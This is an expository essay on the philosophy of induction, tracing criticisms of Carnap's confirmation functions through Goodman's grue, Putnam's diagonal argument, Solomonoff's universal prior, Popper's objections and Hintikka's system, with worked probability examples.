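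In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* Goodman showed that "green" can be defined in terms of "grue" and "bleen" just as well as the reverse. An emerald is green if somebody examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" would be the artificial word whose definition mentions a time. A rule against predicates that mention times therefore excludes "grue" in our language and "green" in theirs.

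MacBride thinks that this argument overlooks Carnap's 1947 claim that the property green is simple, whichever words a language treats as basic. If there are facts of this kind, it doesn't matter that Goodman could write both sets of definitions. The philosopher David Lewis later held a similar view, that some properties are more natural than others because things that share them really resemble each other, and that green is more natural than grue. But this defence is awkward for Carnap, who had spent much of his career trying to keep metaphysics out of science. Hilary Putnam, another philosopher, complained that views of this sort "merely turn logic into metaphysics".

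Carnap's last system excluded grue with a more modest rule, which required basic properties to belong to a single type, or "modality". Philosophers objected that one could just as well declare grue and bleen a modality of their own, and that Carnap had never defined the term clearly enough to prevent this. Carnap himself wrote that it would be desirable to clarify the concept further.

Maher replies that anyone who calls grue and bleen a modality is using the word differently from Carnap. He thinks Carnap's examples let "readers of good will" recognize a modality in most cases. He also points out that the word "modality" never appears in the finished definition. Anyone who sets up a confirmation function lists its basic properties, and the rule about modalities is informal advice on choosing a good list. This is a fair answer to the charge that the function itself is vague. But it leaves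 the exclusion of grue to a human reader's understanding of some examples, which comes before the formula.

The modality rule would not be enough in any case, because whether a property is projectible can depend on the situation. Groves (2015), in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, gives the example of a deck of cards, popular in Germany, that contains a fixed number of green cards. Although green belongs to a single modality and is as simple as a colour can be, each green card drawn makes the next card less likely to be green. A list of approved properties could not determine whether green is projectible here without information about the deck.

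### Grue as a choice of language

Another response is to accept that the answer depends on the language but deny that this is a fault in the logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Carnap this way. He had already written in 1950 that a degree of confirmation is relative to a language as well as to the evidence. On this reading, whether to reason with "green" or "grue" is a practical question about which framework to adopt. Anyone who has to choose scientific concepts faces this question, whether or not they use Carnap's formulas.

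This fits Carnap's general philosophy well, and it removes any formal contradiction, since the two probabilities belong to different frameworks. But it means that a person who expects a blue emerald has made a poor practical choice rather than a logical mistake, and it is hard to say what makes the choice poor. Looking at past performance, as Carnap had advised in 1952, cannot help here, because until t the speakers of "green" and "grue" have the same record of success in their predictions about emeralds. Their records differ only after t, when the speaker of "grue" would already have acted on the prediction of blue emeralds. Somebody could then define another predicate with a later t.

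Goodman's own solution relied on how people have used the words. People have often used "green" to make predictions from past cases, so it is entrenched, while "grue" is not. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict about new cases, he preferred the one with the better entrenched predicate. Entrenchment also explains why people don't expect new emeralds to be blue. Unlike absolute simplicity, it is something a historian could investigate.

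Carnap could not have added entrenchment to his existing system, because the history of the word "green" is not part of a logical relation between evidence and hypothesis. Entrenchment also varies between communities. If a community had always made its predictions with "grue", that word would be entrenched there, and Goodman's rule would favor it. Goodman therefore described the habit that leads people to prefer "green", but he gave no independent reason to think that the habit will keep producing correct predictions.

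### Hempel's concession

Hempel's definition of confirmation was syntactic: it depended only on the logical form of sentences, not on what their words mean. He later gave up this approach. In a passage quoted in Hooker's *Goodman, 'Grue' and Hempel*, he wrote that confirmation "cannot be adequately defined by syntactical means alone", and he credited Goodman with making this clear. His example was the predicate "blite", which applies to things examined before t if they are black and to other things if they are white. Every black raven examined before t formally confirms "All ravens are blite". But Hempel thought that no number of these ravens would really support the hypothesis, because it implies that all ravens not examined before t are white.

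Hooker thinks Hempel conceded this for the wrong reason. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" do not contradict each other. Together they imply the odd conclusion that every emerald gets examined before t. They conflict only if some emerald is still unexamined at t, and Hempel's system does not count a bare statement that such an emerald exists as evidence. Hooker finds a different problem that is at least as bad. If the evidence records when each emerald was examined, it confirms the hypothesis that everything gets examined before t, and therefore confirms any hypothesis about what unexamined things are like. If t is a few hours from now, Hempel's definition provides no guidance about tomorrow.

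Boyce argues in *On the Equivalence of Goodman's and Hempel's Paradoxes* that grue is no greater a threat to Hempel's theory than Hempel's own paradox of the ravens, in which a white shoe counts as evidence that all ravens are black. Neither Hooker's argument nor Boyce's does much to protect Carnap, whose method gives conflicting probabilities for the colour of a particular emerald, four-fifths and one-fifth, and someone betting on that colour could not rely on both.

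Carnap's theory may not have been purely syntactic. Groves quotes several recent philosophers who describe it that way and think Goodman refuted it. But he also quotes Richard Jeffrey, who worked closely with Carnap and wrote in 1966 that grue was a much more serious problem for Hempel than for Carnap. Carnap's languages came with meanings attached, and according to Jeffrey, Goodman had made it plain that one must consider those meanings when choosing a confirmation function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives both sides some support. Carnap defined c\* in purely syntactic terms in the appendix to his 1950 book, but he usually stated the general conditions on confirmation functions in terms of meaning.

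Examples with ordinary predicates can also show that form is not enough. Glennan (1994), in *Why There Can't be a Logic of Induction*, compares two experiments. In one, which Carnap had used himself, somebody draws four balls, each black or white, from an urn. In the other, somebody tosses a coin four times. Both have sixteen possible outcomes with the same structure, so a formula that ignores the meanings of the words must treat the two experiments alike. After three white balls, c\* gives a probability of 4/5 that the next is white, which seems sensible. After three heads, it also gives 4/5 for another head, but most people would say the probability is still about 1/2.

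Glennan attributes this to people's different beliefs about how urns and coins produce their results. An urn has fixed contents, and each draw reveals something about them. With a coin that people take to be fair, one toss has no bearing on the next. Carnap could have answered that these beliefs come from earlier observations of coins, and that anyone who applies inductive logic should include all their evidence. Glennan grants that this answer has some merit, but he thinks that nobody can take account of everything they have observed, and that people need theories about how things work to tell which observations are relevant. The philosopher John Norton has since built an account of induction on a similar idea. At the least, a language that can only record heads and tails can't express what people know about coins, so that knowledge has to affect the choice of formula instead.

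### What the system could express and what it could justify

Groves separates two objections to Carnap's inductive logic that philosophers have often treated as one. The first is that the logic cannot express the difference between projectible and non-projectible predicates. The second is that it cannot justify treating one predicate as projectible and another as not.

Groves rejects the charge about expression without dismissing grue as a silly predicate. Many ordinary properties are non-projectible in some situation. Someone eating a tube of mixed fruit sweets may reasonably believe that it contains no more than four blackcurrant ones, so that each blackcurrant sweet makes another one less likely. An ecologist who sees a lone tiger may think it less likely that others will be seen at the same spot, since a lone tiger suggests that the territory does not belong to a mother with cubs. Groves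 would represent such beliefs by writing a separate axiom for each predicate. Some axioms would make an observed instance raise the probability of the next one, and others would make it lower that probability. Carnap's last response to Goodman was similar. He considered a language rich enough to define "grue", and proposed to restrict the axioms about learning from instances so that they did not apply to that predicate.

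The four emeralds show that even c\* can represent the difference. Suppose that "green" is basic, and that somebody defines "grue" from it by using the fact that only the fourth emerald remains unexamined at t. For the fourth emerald, being grue then means being blue. For this person, observing three emeralds that are both green and grue lowers the probability that the fourth is grue from 1/2 to 1/5.

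However, c\* makes every basic predicate projectible, so it cannot represent the belief about the sweets if "blackcurrant" is basic. Someone with that belief needs another function, with more weight on mixed tubes. Such functions exist for a tube, which holds only fourteen or fifteen sweets. In a world with infinitely many individuals, symmetry alone guarantees that observing a basic property never lowers the probability of finding it in the next individual, so representing such a belief there would require giving up symmetry. Within these limits, Groves is right that Carnap's framework can express which predicates are projectible, but it cannot supply one function that suits every language and subject.

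Groves agrees with the critics that Carnap's system cannot show which assumptions about projectibility are right. He answers that nobody else has shown this either, and that Carnap never tried to. If Carnap only wanted to make people's existing assumptions explicit, a system that lets them write down "green is projectible and grue is not" achieves that aim, even if it gives them no reason to believe the statement.

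This defence works better for some of Carnap's aims than for others. In 1950 he still planned to select a single confirmation function, and he gave reasons for his axioms. According to Huber, in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, those reasons came from intuitive judgments about which inductive inferences are valid, which Carnap thought people could make without relying on experience. Huber finds this position curious because Carnap had long denied that anyone could know truths without experience unless they were true by logic or meaning alone. Grue makes the position more awkward. The judgment that the fourth emerald will probably be green is about as firm as any inductive judgment people have, but it is a judgment about green. Someone who saw only the form of the sentences, with a letter in place of the colour word, would have no intuition about which prediction to prefer.

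The charge about justification therefore succeeds against the hope that logic alone could determine how strongly the data support a theory. It is a weak objection to a system meant for people who already know which predicates they trust and want to work out what follows. Goodman allowed for this use. He called Carnap and Hempel's work valuable and thought that people could apply it "whenever we discover what a projectible or confirmable predicate is".

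That remark can sound like a complaint that Carnap formalized confirmation too early, since he had not listed the choice of predicates among the things to clarify before he wrote down c\*. But Goodman found the problem by working through exact definitions, within a year of Carnap's first papers. The older, vaguer principle that the future will resemble the past had let people assume the right resemblances without noticing. Waiting for a definition of projectibility would not obviously have been wiser, since philosophers still do not agree on one.

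## The view that no single method can learn everything

Goodman had shown that Carnap's formulas give different answers in different languages. Hilary Putnam found a problem that remains even if everyone uses the same language. He wrote his argument in the mid-1950s and published it in 1963 in a volume of essays on Carnap, which included Carnap's replies. Putnam proved that for any prediction method a computer could carry out, a computer could also produce some pattern that the method would never learn.

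### Putnam's construction

Suppose someone observes birds one at a time, in a fixed order, and uses a confirmation function to predict whether the next one is blue. The function is computable if a program could calculate its value for any evidence, given enough time and memory. A sequence of birds is computable if a program could list their colours in order.

Putnam described how to build a computable sequence on which a given computable function fails. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg gives a simplified version in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018). At each step, we calculate the probability the function gives to "the next bird is blue". If it is above 1/2, we make the next bird some other colour. If not, we make it blue. We then add that bird to the evidence and repeat.

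Applied to c\* with "blue" as the only predicate, these instructions give the following sequence:

| Bird | Probability of blue under c\* | Colour chosen | Probability c\* gave to the chosen colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | blue | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | not blue | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | blue | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/5 | not blue | 2/5 |
| 5 | 1/2 | blue | 1/2 |
| 6 | 4/7 | not blue | 3/7 |

The birds alternate in colour. Most people would notice this within a dozen birds, but someone who uses c\* never gives the colour that comes next a probability above 1/2, because c\* does not depend on the order of the evidence.

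Somebody could easily write a better function that checks for alternation, but the same instructions would then produce a different sequence on which that function also fails. The instructions work on every computable function because they use only its next prediction. The resulting sequence is always computable, since a program can calculate each prediction and then choose the colour. So every bird confirms a true, computable hypothesis, yet the function never gives the hypothesis's next instance a probability above 1/2. Other methods may easily learn that sequence, but each computable method has some sequence it can't learn.

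Putnam thought that an adequate confirmation function would have to meet two conditions, and the construction shows that no function can meet both:

- If a computable hypothesis is true, the probability of its next instance eventually rises above 1/2 and stays there.
- The function is computable.

He required the function to learn every computable pattern because he thought that scientists would eventually discover any such pattern, and Carnap wanted to reconstruct how they reason. He required it to be computable because otherwise it would be "of no use to anybody". (Putnam's own version was slightly weaker. People only had to be able to calculate how many more confirming instances would bring the probability of the next one above 1/2.)

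The claim about scientists is doubtful. If a computer could in principle reproduce their reasoning, the construction applies to them too, and there is some computable pattern they would never discover.

In a radio talk, Putnam described a system of inductive logic as the design for a learning machine, and concluded that no such machine could be the "cleverest possible". He thought that good predictions depend on theories, which somebody has to invent. If a rule could go straight from observations to the best prediction, he wrote, "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)." He thought the existence of such a rule followed from Carnap's assumption that degree of confirmation can be adequately defined, though he did not accuse Carnap of believing in one.

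### Carnap's reply

Carnap answered that Putnam's difficulties did not arise for his published systems, which did not deal with ordered sequences. Their languages could not express that one bird came before another. But he had acknowledged elsewhere that a fuller inductive logic would have to take account of order. He would then require it to learn only "laws of finite span", in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes immediately before it. Putnam had argued that an adequate function should learn patterns such as a sequence with red at every prime-numbered position. Carnap replied that "no physicist would seriously consider a law like Putnam's prime number law".

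This restriction removes the contradiction, at least for deterministic laws. A deterministic law of finite span produces a sequence that eventually repeats, and a program can list all such sequences. A computable method can therefore learn every sequence on the list by giving each a positive weight and predicting according to the total weight of those that still fit the evidence. Putnam's instructions still produce a sequence that this method can't learn, but that sequence never settles into repetition, so Carnap would not have required any method to learn it. The alternating birds, however, follow a law of finite span, so by Carnap's own standard c\* is too weak for a language that can express order.

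Carnap also accepted part of Putnam's positive proposal. Putnam had described a method that he thought avoided the problem, in which scientists propose hypotheses and use the earliest one that fits all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, scientists who follow this method will eventually accept and keep it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap took up the suggestion that acceptance might depend on which hypotheses scientists had proposed, and in what order. This was a small concession, since he had always left the invention of hypotheses to intuition and luck. He also agreed that science needs theories, and wrote that inductive logic would need a new version for theoretical language.

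Sterkenburg argues that Putnam's comparison was unfair because his method relies on somebody else to supply the hypotheses. If a program supplies them, the program and the method together are another computable method, and there is a sequence that they can't learn. No program can supply all the computable hypotheses and nothing else. Human imagination might do better, but nobody has shown that it can. The philosophers Kelly, Juhl and Glymour had already asked why Carnap's methods should not have the same outside help.

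Sterkenburg explains that a confirmation function can give each hypothesis in a chosen set a positive weight, predict with the weighted average of their predictions, and shift weight towards those that do well. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the predictions converge on it. Confirmation functions are therefore at no disadvantage compared with Putnam's own method. But this defence also extends Putnam's proof to every method with fixed, computable rules, so no later improvement to inductive logic could have produced such a method that learns every computable pattern.

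### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published a theory of prediction meant to be at least as good as any other that anyone might propose. He presented it as a continuation of Carnap's work and stated the problem "in the language of Carnap", as finding how strongly a long sequence of symbols confirms that a particular symbol comes next. According to Sterkenburg's doctoral thesis, Solomonoff had been a student in Chicago while Carnap was there, and he drew on their contact and on discussions at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where artificial intelligence began as a field. Solomonoff also hoped to predict directly from past data without formulating laws. From his reading of the two texts, Sterkenburg thinks this probably came from Carnap too. Solomonoff added the central role of computer programs.

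Solomonoff's idea was to give a sequence a high initial probability if short programs can produce it. Imagine a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and choose the bits of its program by tossing a coin. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves its chance. The universal prior gives a sequence x the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

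$$M(x)=\sum_{p}2^{-|p|}$$

Here p ranges over the programs whose output begins with x, except those that only add bits to a shorter program whose output also begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. The predicted probability that the next symbol is a is M(xa)/M(x), where xa is the sequence x followed by a. Carnap used the same ratio, but his weights came from structure descriptions instead of programs.

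As a simplified example, suppose six birds have alternated between blue and not blue, starting with blue, and only two programs fit this evidence. A 12-bit program alternates forever, and a 20-bit program alternates for six birds and then lists only birds that are not blue. The shorter program has $2^8 = 256$ times the weight of the longer, so the probability that the seventh bird is blue is 256/257, or about 0.996. In the actual definition, infinitely many programs fit any evidence.

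The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin later made the theory rigorous. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that the prior is equivalent to a weighted average over a huge class of prediction methods that includes every computable one. If a method in this class has weight w, the prior gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the method gives it. Suppose we score a method by adding up $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to each symbol that came next, so that lower scores are better. The prior's score then exceeds that method's by at most $-\log_2 w$, which is 10 bits for a weight of 1/1024, however long the sequence is. The prior also learns every computable pattern, including the alternating birds and Putnam's prime numbers.

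Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that computable processes include essentially any conceivable natural environment. If so, a method that learns all computable processes has no important gaps. Sterkenburg replies that their claim is an assumption about nature that is hard to evaluate.

### Why nobody can calculate it

Since the universal prior learns every computable pattern, Putnam's proof implies that it cannot be computable. Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs eventually print x, but some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and no general procedure can distinguish all of these from programs that are just slow. One can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each one's weight when it prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but no general method can determine how far below M(x) it still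 is.

Predictions are even harder to calculate, because each one is a ratio of two such totals and an estimate of it can rise or fall. Sterkenburg adapts Putnam's construction to show that no program can even produce estimates that only rise towards the correct prediction. Suppose one could. Keep adding blue birds until the estimated probability of another blue bird exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because the prior would learn a sequence of nothing but blue birds. Make the next bird a different colour, then return to blue birds until the estimate exceeds 1/2 again, and so on. A program could produce this whole sequence, so the prior should learn it. But the prior would have given more than 1/2 to blue each time a bird of another colour appeared, which contradicts its having learned the sequence.

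Anyone who needs a forecast by a deadline has to stop the calculation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and there is a pattern it never learns. Solomonoff suggested that the prior could still serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg answers that for any computable method, one can choose a universal computer that makes it count as an approximation, so the standard excludes no computable method.

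### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Any universal language can run a translator for any other, so the shortest programs for the same sequence in two languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translator. This makes the choice of language unimportant for very long sequences. But there is no limit on how long the translator can be, and people only have a finite amount of data.

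In the bird example, one could design a language in which the program that alternates forever is 20 bits long and the other program is 12. The probability that the seventh bird is blue would then be 1/257 instead of 256/257. This resembles the disagreement between speakers of "green" and "grue". If a computable process generates the data, users of either language will almost certainly converge on the right probabilities, but there is no general limit on how long this will take.

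Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that the usual answers to these two problems don't work together. Advocates answer the worry about language by pointing out that different versions of the prior converge in the long run, and the worry about computability by recommending computable approximations. But two computable approximations need not converge, even on data from a computable process. So someone who predicts with an approximation can't use long-run agreement to dismiss the choice of language. Neth thinks that a principled way to choose a universal computer would help, but that nobody has one.

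### Norton's material theory

The philosopher John Norton draws a more radical conclusion from the difficulties with universal rules. In 2003 he proposed a material theory of induction, in which facts about a particular subject determine which inductive inferences are good, and good inferences share no universal form. One of his examples compares bismuth with wax. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples probably do. Some samples of wax also melt at a certain temperature, but it would be rash to conclude that all wax does. The two inferences have the same form, but the one about bismuth is good because bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, while "wax" covers many different mixtures.

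The same theory accounts for Glennan's urn and coin, which call for different predictions even though their outcomes have the same form. Probabilities are appropriate where facts about the subject support their use, and Norton does not think they suit every inductive inference.

The main objection is that the facts themselves need support. Chemists learned that elements have uniform properties by examining samples and generalizing. That generalization needed further facts to justify it. Continuing to ask what supports each set of facts seems to lead to an endless regress, a circle, or a starting point with no support. Norton replies that the results of different sciences support one another in a large network, and that no universal rule needs its own justification. Critics can answer that false beliefs might also support one another, so mutual support does not show that any belief in the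 network is true.

I think that's a serious objection to any claim that Norton has solved the problem of induction, but it gives no reason to go back to a universal rule.

Carnap and Solomonoff face the same regress when asked why they chose one confirmation function or universal computer over another. A more practical weakness is that the theory offers little general help in judging how much a fact supports an inference. Knowing that elements are generally uniform makes the conclusion about bismuth reasonable, but it does not settle whether three samples are enough.

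### One rule or many

Putnam's proof applies to any computable way of making predictions, whether or not anybody has written it down. This includes a forecaster's unstated habits if a computer could reproduce them, so the proof is no reason to prefer informal judgment to exact rules. It counts against the hope for a single computable rule that learns every computable pattern. An exact rule can still succeed completely within a narrower class, as Carnap's laws of finite span show.

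Norton's examples raise a different difficulty for Carnap, who in 1952 wanted each person to adopt one inductive method and use it for everything. Someone who knows about urns and coins would want a small λ for an urn, to learn quickly from the draws, and a very large λ for a coin that is almost certainly fair. Both are exact methods from Carnap's continuum, but the continuum has no rule for deciding which one suits a given case.

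Sterkenburg gives similar advice about machine learning. Every learning method that a computer can run has an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that help it with some data and hurt it with other data. He discusses Mingard and colleagues (2025), who chose a neural network's parameters at random and found that the network was much more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones. They measured simplicity with a standard compression algorithm and saw a similarity to Solomonoff's universal prior. Sterkenburg finds the bias interesting but doubts that the comparison explains much. He thinks it is more useful to ask which kinds of data the bias is appropriate for.

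## The view that Carnap formalized an unclear concept

In 1954 Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science who worked in London, published an objection that would apply even if one of Carnap's functions had predicted perfectly. He argued that "degree of confirmation" confused how probable a hypothesis is on the evidence with how much the evidence adds to its support. *Corroboration and Probability* (Vincent 1963) quotes Popper's claim to have given "a mathematical refutation" of every theory that identifies confirmation with probability. Popper's targets included Keynes, Jeffreys and Reichenbach as well as Carnap.

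### Firmness and increase in firmness

Popper's example was a single throw of a fair die in which somebody reports only that the number is even.

| Hypothesis | Probability before the report | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|
| The throw is a six | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| The throw is not a six | 5/6 | 2/3 |

The report doubles the probability of a six, so it is evidence for "a six" and against "not a six". But in all of Carnap's systems, a hypothesis's degree of confirmation is its probability given the evidence. The report therefore confirms "not a six" to degree 2/3 and "a six" only to degree 1/3, so the hypothesis that the evidence counts against is better confirmed.

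A hypothesis can also have a high degree of confirmation on evidence that has no bearing on it. The philosopher Branden Fitelson's article *Inductive Logic* gives the example of a man, Fred Fox, who has been taking birth control pills for a year. On this evidence, the hypothesis that he is not pregnant has a degree of confirmation close to 1, but the degree would be just as high if he had never taken a pill.

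Carnap answered in the preface to the 1962 edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability* by giving the two ideas separate names. Firmness is how probable a hypothesis is on the evidence. Increase in firmness is how much the evidence raises that probability. After the report about the die, "not a six" has a firmness of 2/3, and its increase in firmness is negative. Carnap said that conditional probability, which his functions measure, was the right explicatum for firmness.

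The two concepts follow different rules. Most people would accept that evidence for a hypothesis is also evidence for anything that follows from it. Something like this is true for firmness, because whatever follows from a hypothesis is at least as probable as the hypothesis itself, but it is false for increase in firmness. For example, "a six or an odd number" follows from "a six". The report that the number is even raises the probability of "a six" from 1/6 to 1/3 but lowers that of "a six or an odd number" from 2/3 to 1/3. Someone who has not separated the two senses can easily adopt a set of plausible principles about "confirms" that no single concept satisfies.

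Carnap clarified his concept informally at some length before he wrote his formulas, but this did not expose the ambiguity. Sznajder (2021), in *Probability and confirmation in logical empiricism*, lists the ways in which Carnap first described the concept he wanted to explicate: as a measure of evidential support, as a fair betting quotient, and as an estimate of a relative frequency. Carnap treated these as descriptions of one concept, but the die example separates the first from the other two. After the report that the throw was even, 2/3 is the fair betting quotient on "not a six" and a good estimate of how often even throws are not sixes. But 2/3 is plainly wrong as a measure of how far the report supports "not a six", since the report counts against it.

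The 1962 preface left the body of the book largely unchanged. The book's theorems were still true because they are about conditional probability. But Fitelson points out that in 1950 Carnap had used "degree of confirmation" and "weight of evidence" as synonyms, so readers of the second edition had to remember that the numbers do not measure weight of evidence in the ordinary sense.

A measure of the other concept already existed. In 1952, two years before Popper's article, Carnap's collaborator John Kemeny and the philosopher Paul Oppenheim had proposed the following formula, in which P(E given H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true:

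$$\frac{P(E\text{ given }H)-P(E\text{ given not }H)}{P(E\text{ given }H)+P(E\text{ given not }H)}$$

An even number is certain if the throw is a six and has a probability of 2/5 otherwise. The report of an even number therefore supports "a six" to degree (1 − 2/5)/(1 + 2/5) = 3/7, and "not a six" to degree −3/7. The measure gives 0 for Fred Fox's pills. It reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the evidence proves the hypothesis.

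Carnap knew of this measure but did not mention it in the preface. The measure he suggested there does not give all conclusive proofs the same top score. Subtracting the old probability from the new one has the same drawback. Learning that the throw is a six proves both "a six" and "an even number", but it raises the probability of the first by 5/6 and of the second by only 1/2.

According to Michalos's *The Popper-Carnap Controversy*, the Israeli philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel defended Carnap within months, replying that the problem Popper had found was "verbal" and that Carnap had made no serious error. Bar-Hillel and Kemeny both held that Popper and Carnap were explicating different concepts under the same name, which Popper denied. Their reply protects Carnap's theorems, but it is a weak defence of his procedure. The informal first step of that procedure was supposed to catch this kind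 of ambiguity, yet the ambiguity came to light four years after the book appeared.

Separating two senses of confirmation may not have been enough either. Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, imagine ten throws of a fair die. At the start, the probability that all ten will be sixes is about one in 60 million. After nine sixes it has risen to 1/6, an enormous increase in firmness. But the tenth throw is no more likely to be a six than before. The nine throws made the generalization more probable only because they left a single throw that could falsify it. Schroeder and Preston think that scientists would not call this confirmation, because scientists want evidence for a generalization to be evidence about unexamined cases.

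### The zero probability of laws

Scientists also say that evidence has confirmed a law, and in a large world c\*, Carnap's preferred function of 1950, makes this almost impossible. Suppose that a world contains N individuals and that people have examined n of them, all of which were B. To find the probability that all N are B, one multiplies the probability that the next individual is B by the probability that the one after it is B too, and so on to the last:

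$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}\times\frac{n+2}{n+3}\times\cdots\times\frac{N}{N+1}=\frac{n+1}{N+1}$$

Each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it. After 1,000 positive cases in a world of 1,000,000 individuals, the law has a probability of 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.001. To raise it to 1/2, someone would have to examine about half a million individuals and find no exception. As the number of individuals, N, grows, the probability tends to 0 for any fixed number of positive cases.

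Carnap granted in 1945 that this "may seem astonishing at first sight". He also proved, more generally, that in an infinite world c\* gives every statement that mentions no particular individual an initial probability of either 0 or 1. "Everything is B" gets 0, so "something is not B" gets 1. Someone who uses c\* in an infinite world must therefore be virtually certain that an exception exists, and no run of positive cases will weaken that belief.

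Carnap responded by reconsidering what people mean when they call a law well confirmed. He imagined an engineer who explains a bridge's dimensions by citing some laws of mechanics and saying that they are very reliable. Carnap thought the engineer would not bet on those laws holding in billions of billions of cases throughout space and time, and meant only that this bridge will not be an exception, or perhaps that no bridge built in the next thousand years will be. So Carnap proposed to measure a law's reliability by the probability that it holds in the next instance. After 1,000 positive cases, that probability is 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999, whatever the size of the world.

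Carnap needed a further refinement for laws such as "all swans are white", because anything that isn't a swan also complies with them. Suppose that a language has only the predicates "swan" and "white", and that somebody has examined 1,000 things, none of them a swan. Under c\*, the probability that the next thing will comply with the law is 1,003/1,004. But the probability that the next swan will be white is only 1/2, since no swan has been examined. Carnap thought that the second probability was often closer to what people mean by the reliability of the law.

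Carnap concluded that people can make predictions without laws. Someone who has seen many white swans can predict that the next one will be white without first deciding whether all swans are white. He thought laws were still useful in textbooks because they help people find predictions efficiently.

The engineer example is persuasive, and most practical decisions do depend on a limited number of cases. But the probability that c\* assigns to a series of positive cases falls as the series gets longer. After 1,000 positive cases, the probability that the next 100 are all positive is 1,001/1,101, or about 0.91, and for the next 1,000 it is only about 0.50. An engineer with so little confidence in the next thousand bridges would be unlikely to call the laws of mechanics very reliable.

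The larger objection is that Carnap changed the question. Someone who asks how well the evidence supports Newton's first law is asking about a claim that covers every body, and Schroeder and Preston point out that such unlimited generalizations are among the main concerns of scientific theories. The order of events also counts against Carnap. He defined a function, found that it gave laws no support in an infinite world, and only then offered an account of "well confirmed" on which this did not matter. That account may still be right about engineers, but his formula gave him a strong reason to adopt it.

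Popper had argued that laws have zero probability, and he took this as another sign that confirmation is not a probability. However, the rules of probability do not require this. In 1966 Jaakko Hintikka published a system that avoids it by giving some initial weight to claims about which kinds of thing exist. With the single predicate B, the three claims are that everything is B, that nothing is B, and that there are things of both kinds. In a simple version, each claim gets a weight of 1/3, and predictions follow c\* if both kinds exist.

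Suppose that the first three individuals are B. "Everything is B" made this certain, "nothing is B" ruled it out, and if both kinds exist its probability was 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The probability of the law is now

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+(1/3)(1/4)}=\frac{4}{5}$$

even in an infinite world. After 1,000 positive cases it is 1,001/1,002. A single exception reduces it to 0, and from then on the predictions are those of c\*.

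Besides λ, Hintikka's system has a second parameter that controls how much evidence people need before they become confident of a law. At one extreme of this parameter, the system agrees with Carnap's continuum and gives laws zero probability. When there are more than two kinds of thing, its predictions also depend on how many kinds have turned up so far, unlike those of Carnap's continuum.

The zero therefore came from Carnap's choice of weights, and other weights remove it without giving up regularity or symmetry. Maher calls the criticism legitimate but regards the defect, if it is one, as correctable, and notes that Carnap planned to take up the issue in his last system. This weakens the charge that probability was the wrong kind of concept for confirmation. It gives less support to the claim that Carnap knew in 1945 what he wanted, because Hintikka had to start from the requirement that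 evidence can make a law probable, and Carnap had argued that people could do without that requirement.

### Irrelevant predicates

Suppose that somebody has seen four birds, all blue. Under c\*, the support for "the next bird is blue" depends on whether the language also has a word for "heavy". Nearly everyone would say that it shouldn't, since neither the evidence nor the hypothesis mentions weight. The probability that the next bird is blue is (4 + w)/(4 + k), where k is the number of kinds of thing that the language distinguishes and w is the number of those kinds that are blue. Every additional predicate doubles both k and w, so the effect grows quickly with the vocabulary.

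| Predicates in the language | k | w | Probability after four blue birds out of four | Blue birds in a row needed to reach 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5/6 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6/8 = 3/4 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 12/20 = 3/5 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 516/1,028, about 0.50 | 2,048 |

A person whose language has ten predicates learns almost nothing from seeing four blue birds. They would need to see 2,048 to become as confident as a person with one predicate is after four. A richer vocabulary therefore makes the same evidence count for less, even though it ought to help a scientist.

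Carnap knew in 1950 that adding predicates would change the values, which was one reason he required a language to be complete, with predicates for every qualitative difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* gives his example of a language whose only predicates are "bright" and "hot". The requirement allows this language only for a world whose individuals differ only in brightness and heat. If they can also be hard or soft, the language is incomplete and the values calculated in it are wrong. Nobody knows that the vocabulary of science is complete, so nobody could be sure that any value was final.

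By 1963 Carnap had dropped the completeness requirement and instead required that the degree of confirmation stay the same when the language gains further families of predicates. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos called this the minimal language requirement, because the degree of confirmation then depends only on the smallest language that can express the hypothesis and the evidence. Carnap was now directly requiring what most people would have wanted from the start.

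Maher argues that this problem, which critics still raise, does not affect Carnap's last system, the Basic System. There, "blue" belongs to a family of colours and "heavy" to a family of weights, and Carnap's rules for combining families leave the probabilities for colours unchanged. If blue had a starting probability of 1/2 and λ were 2, then after four blue birds the probability that the next bird is blue would be (4 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 5/6, however many other families the language contained.

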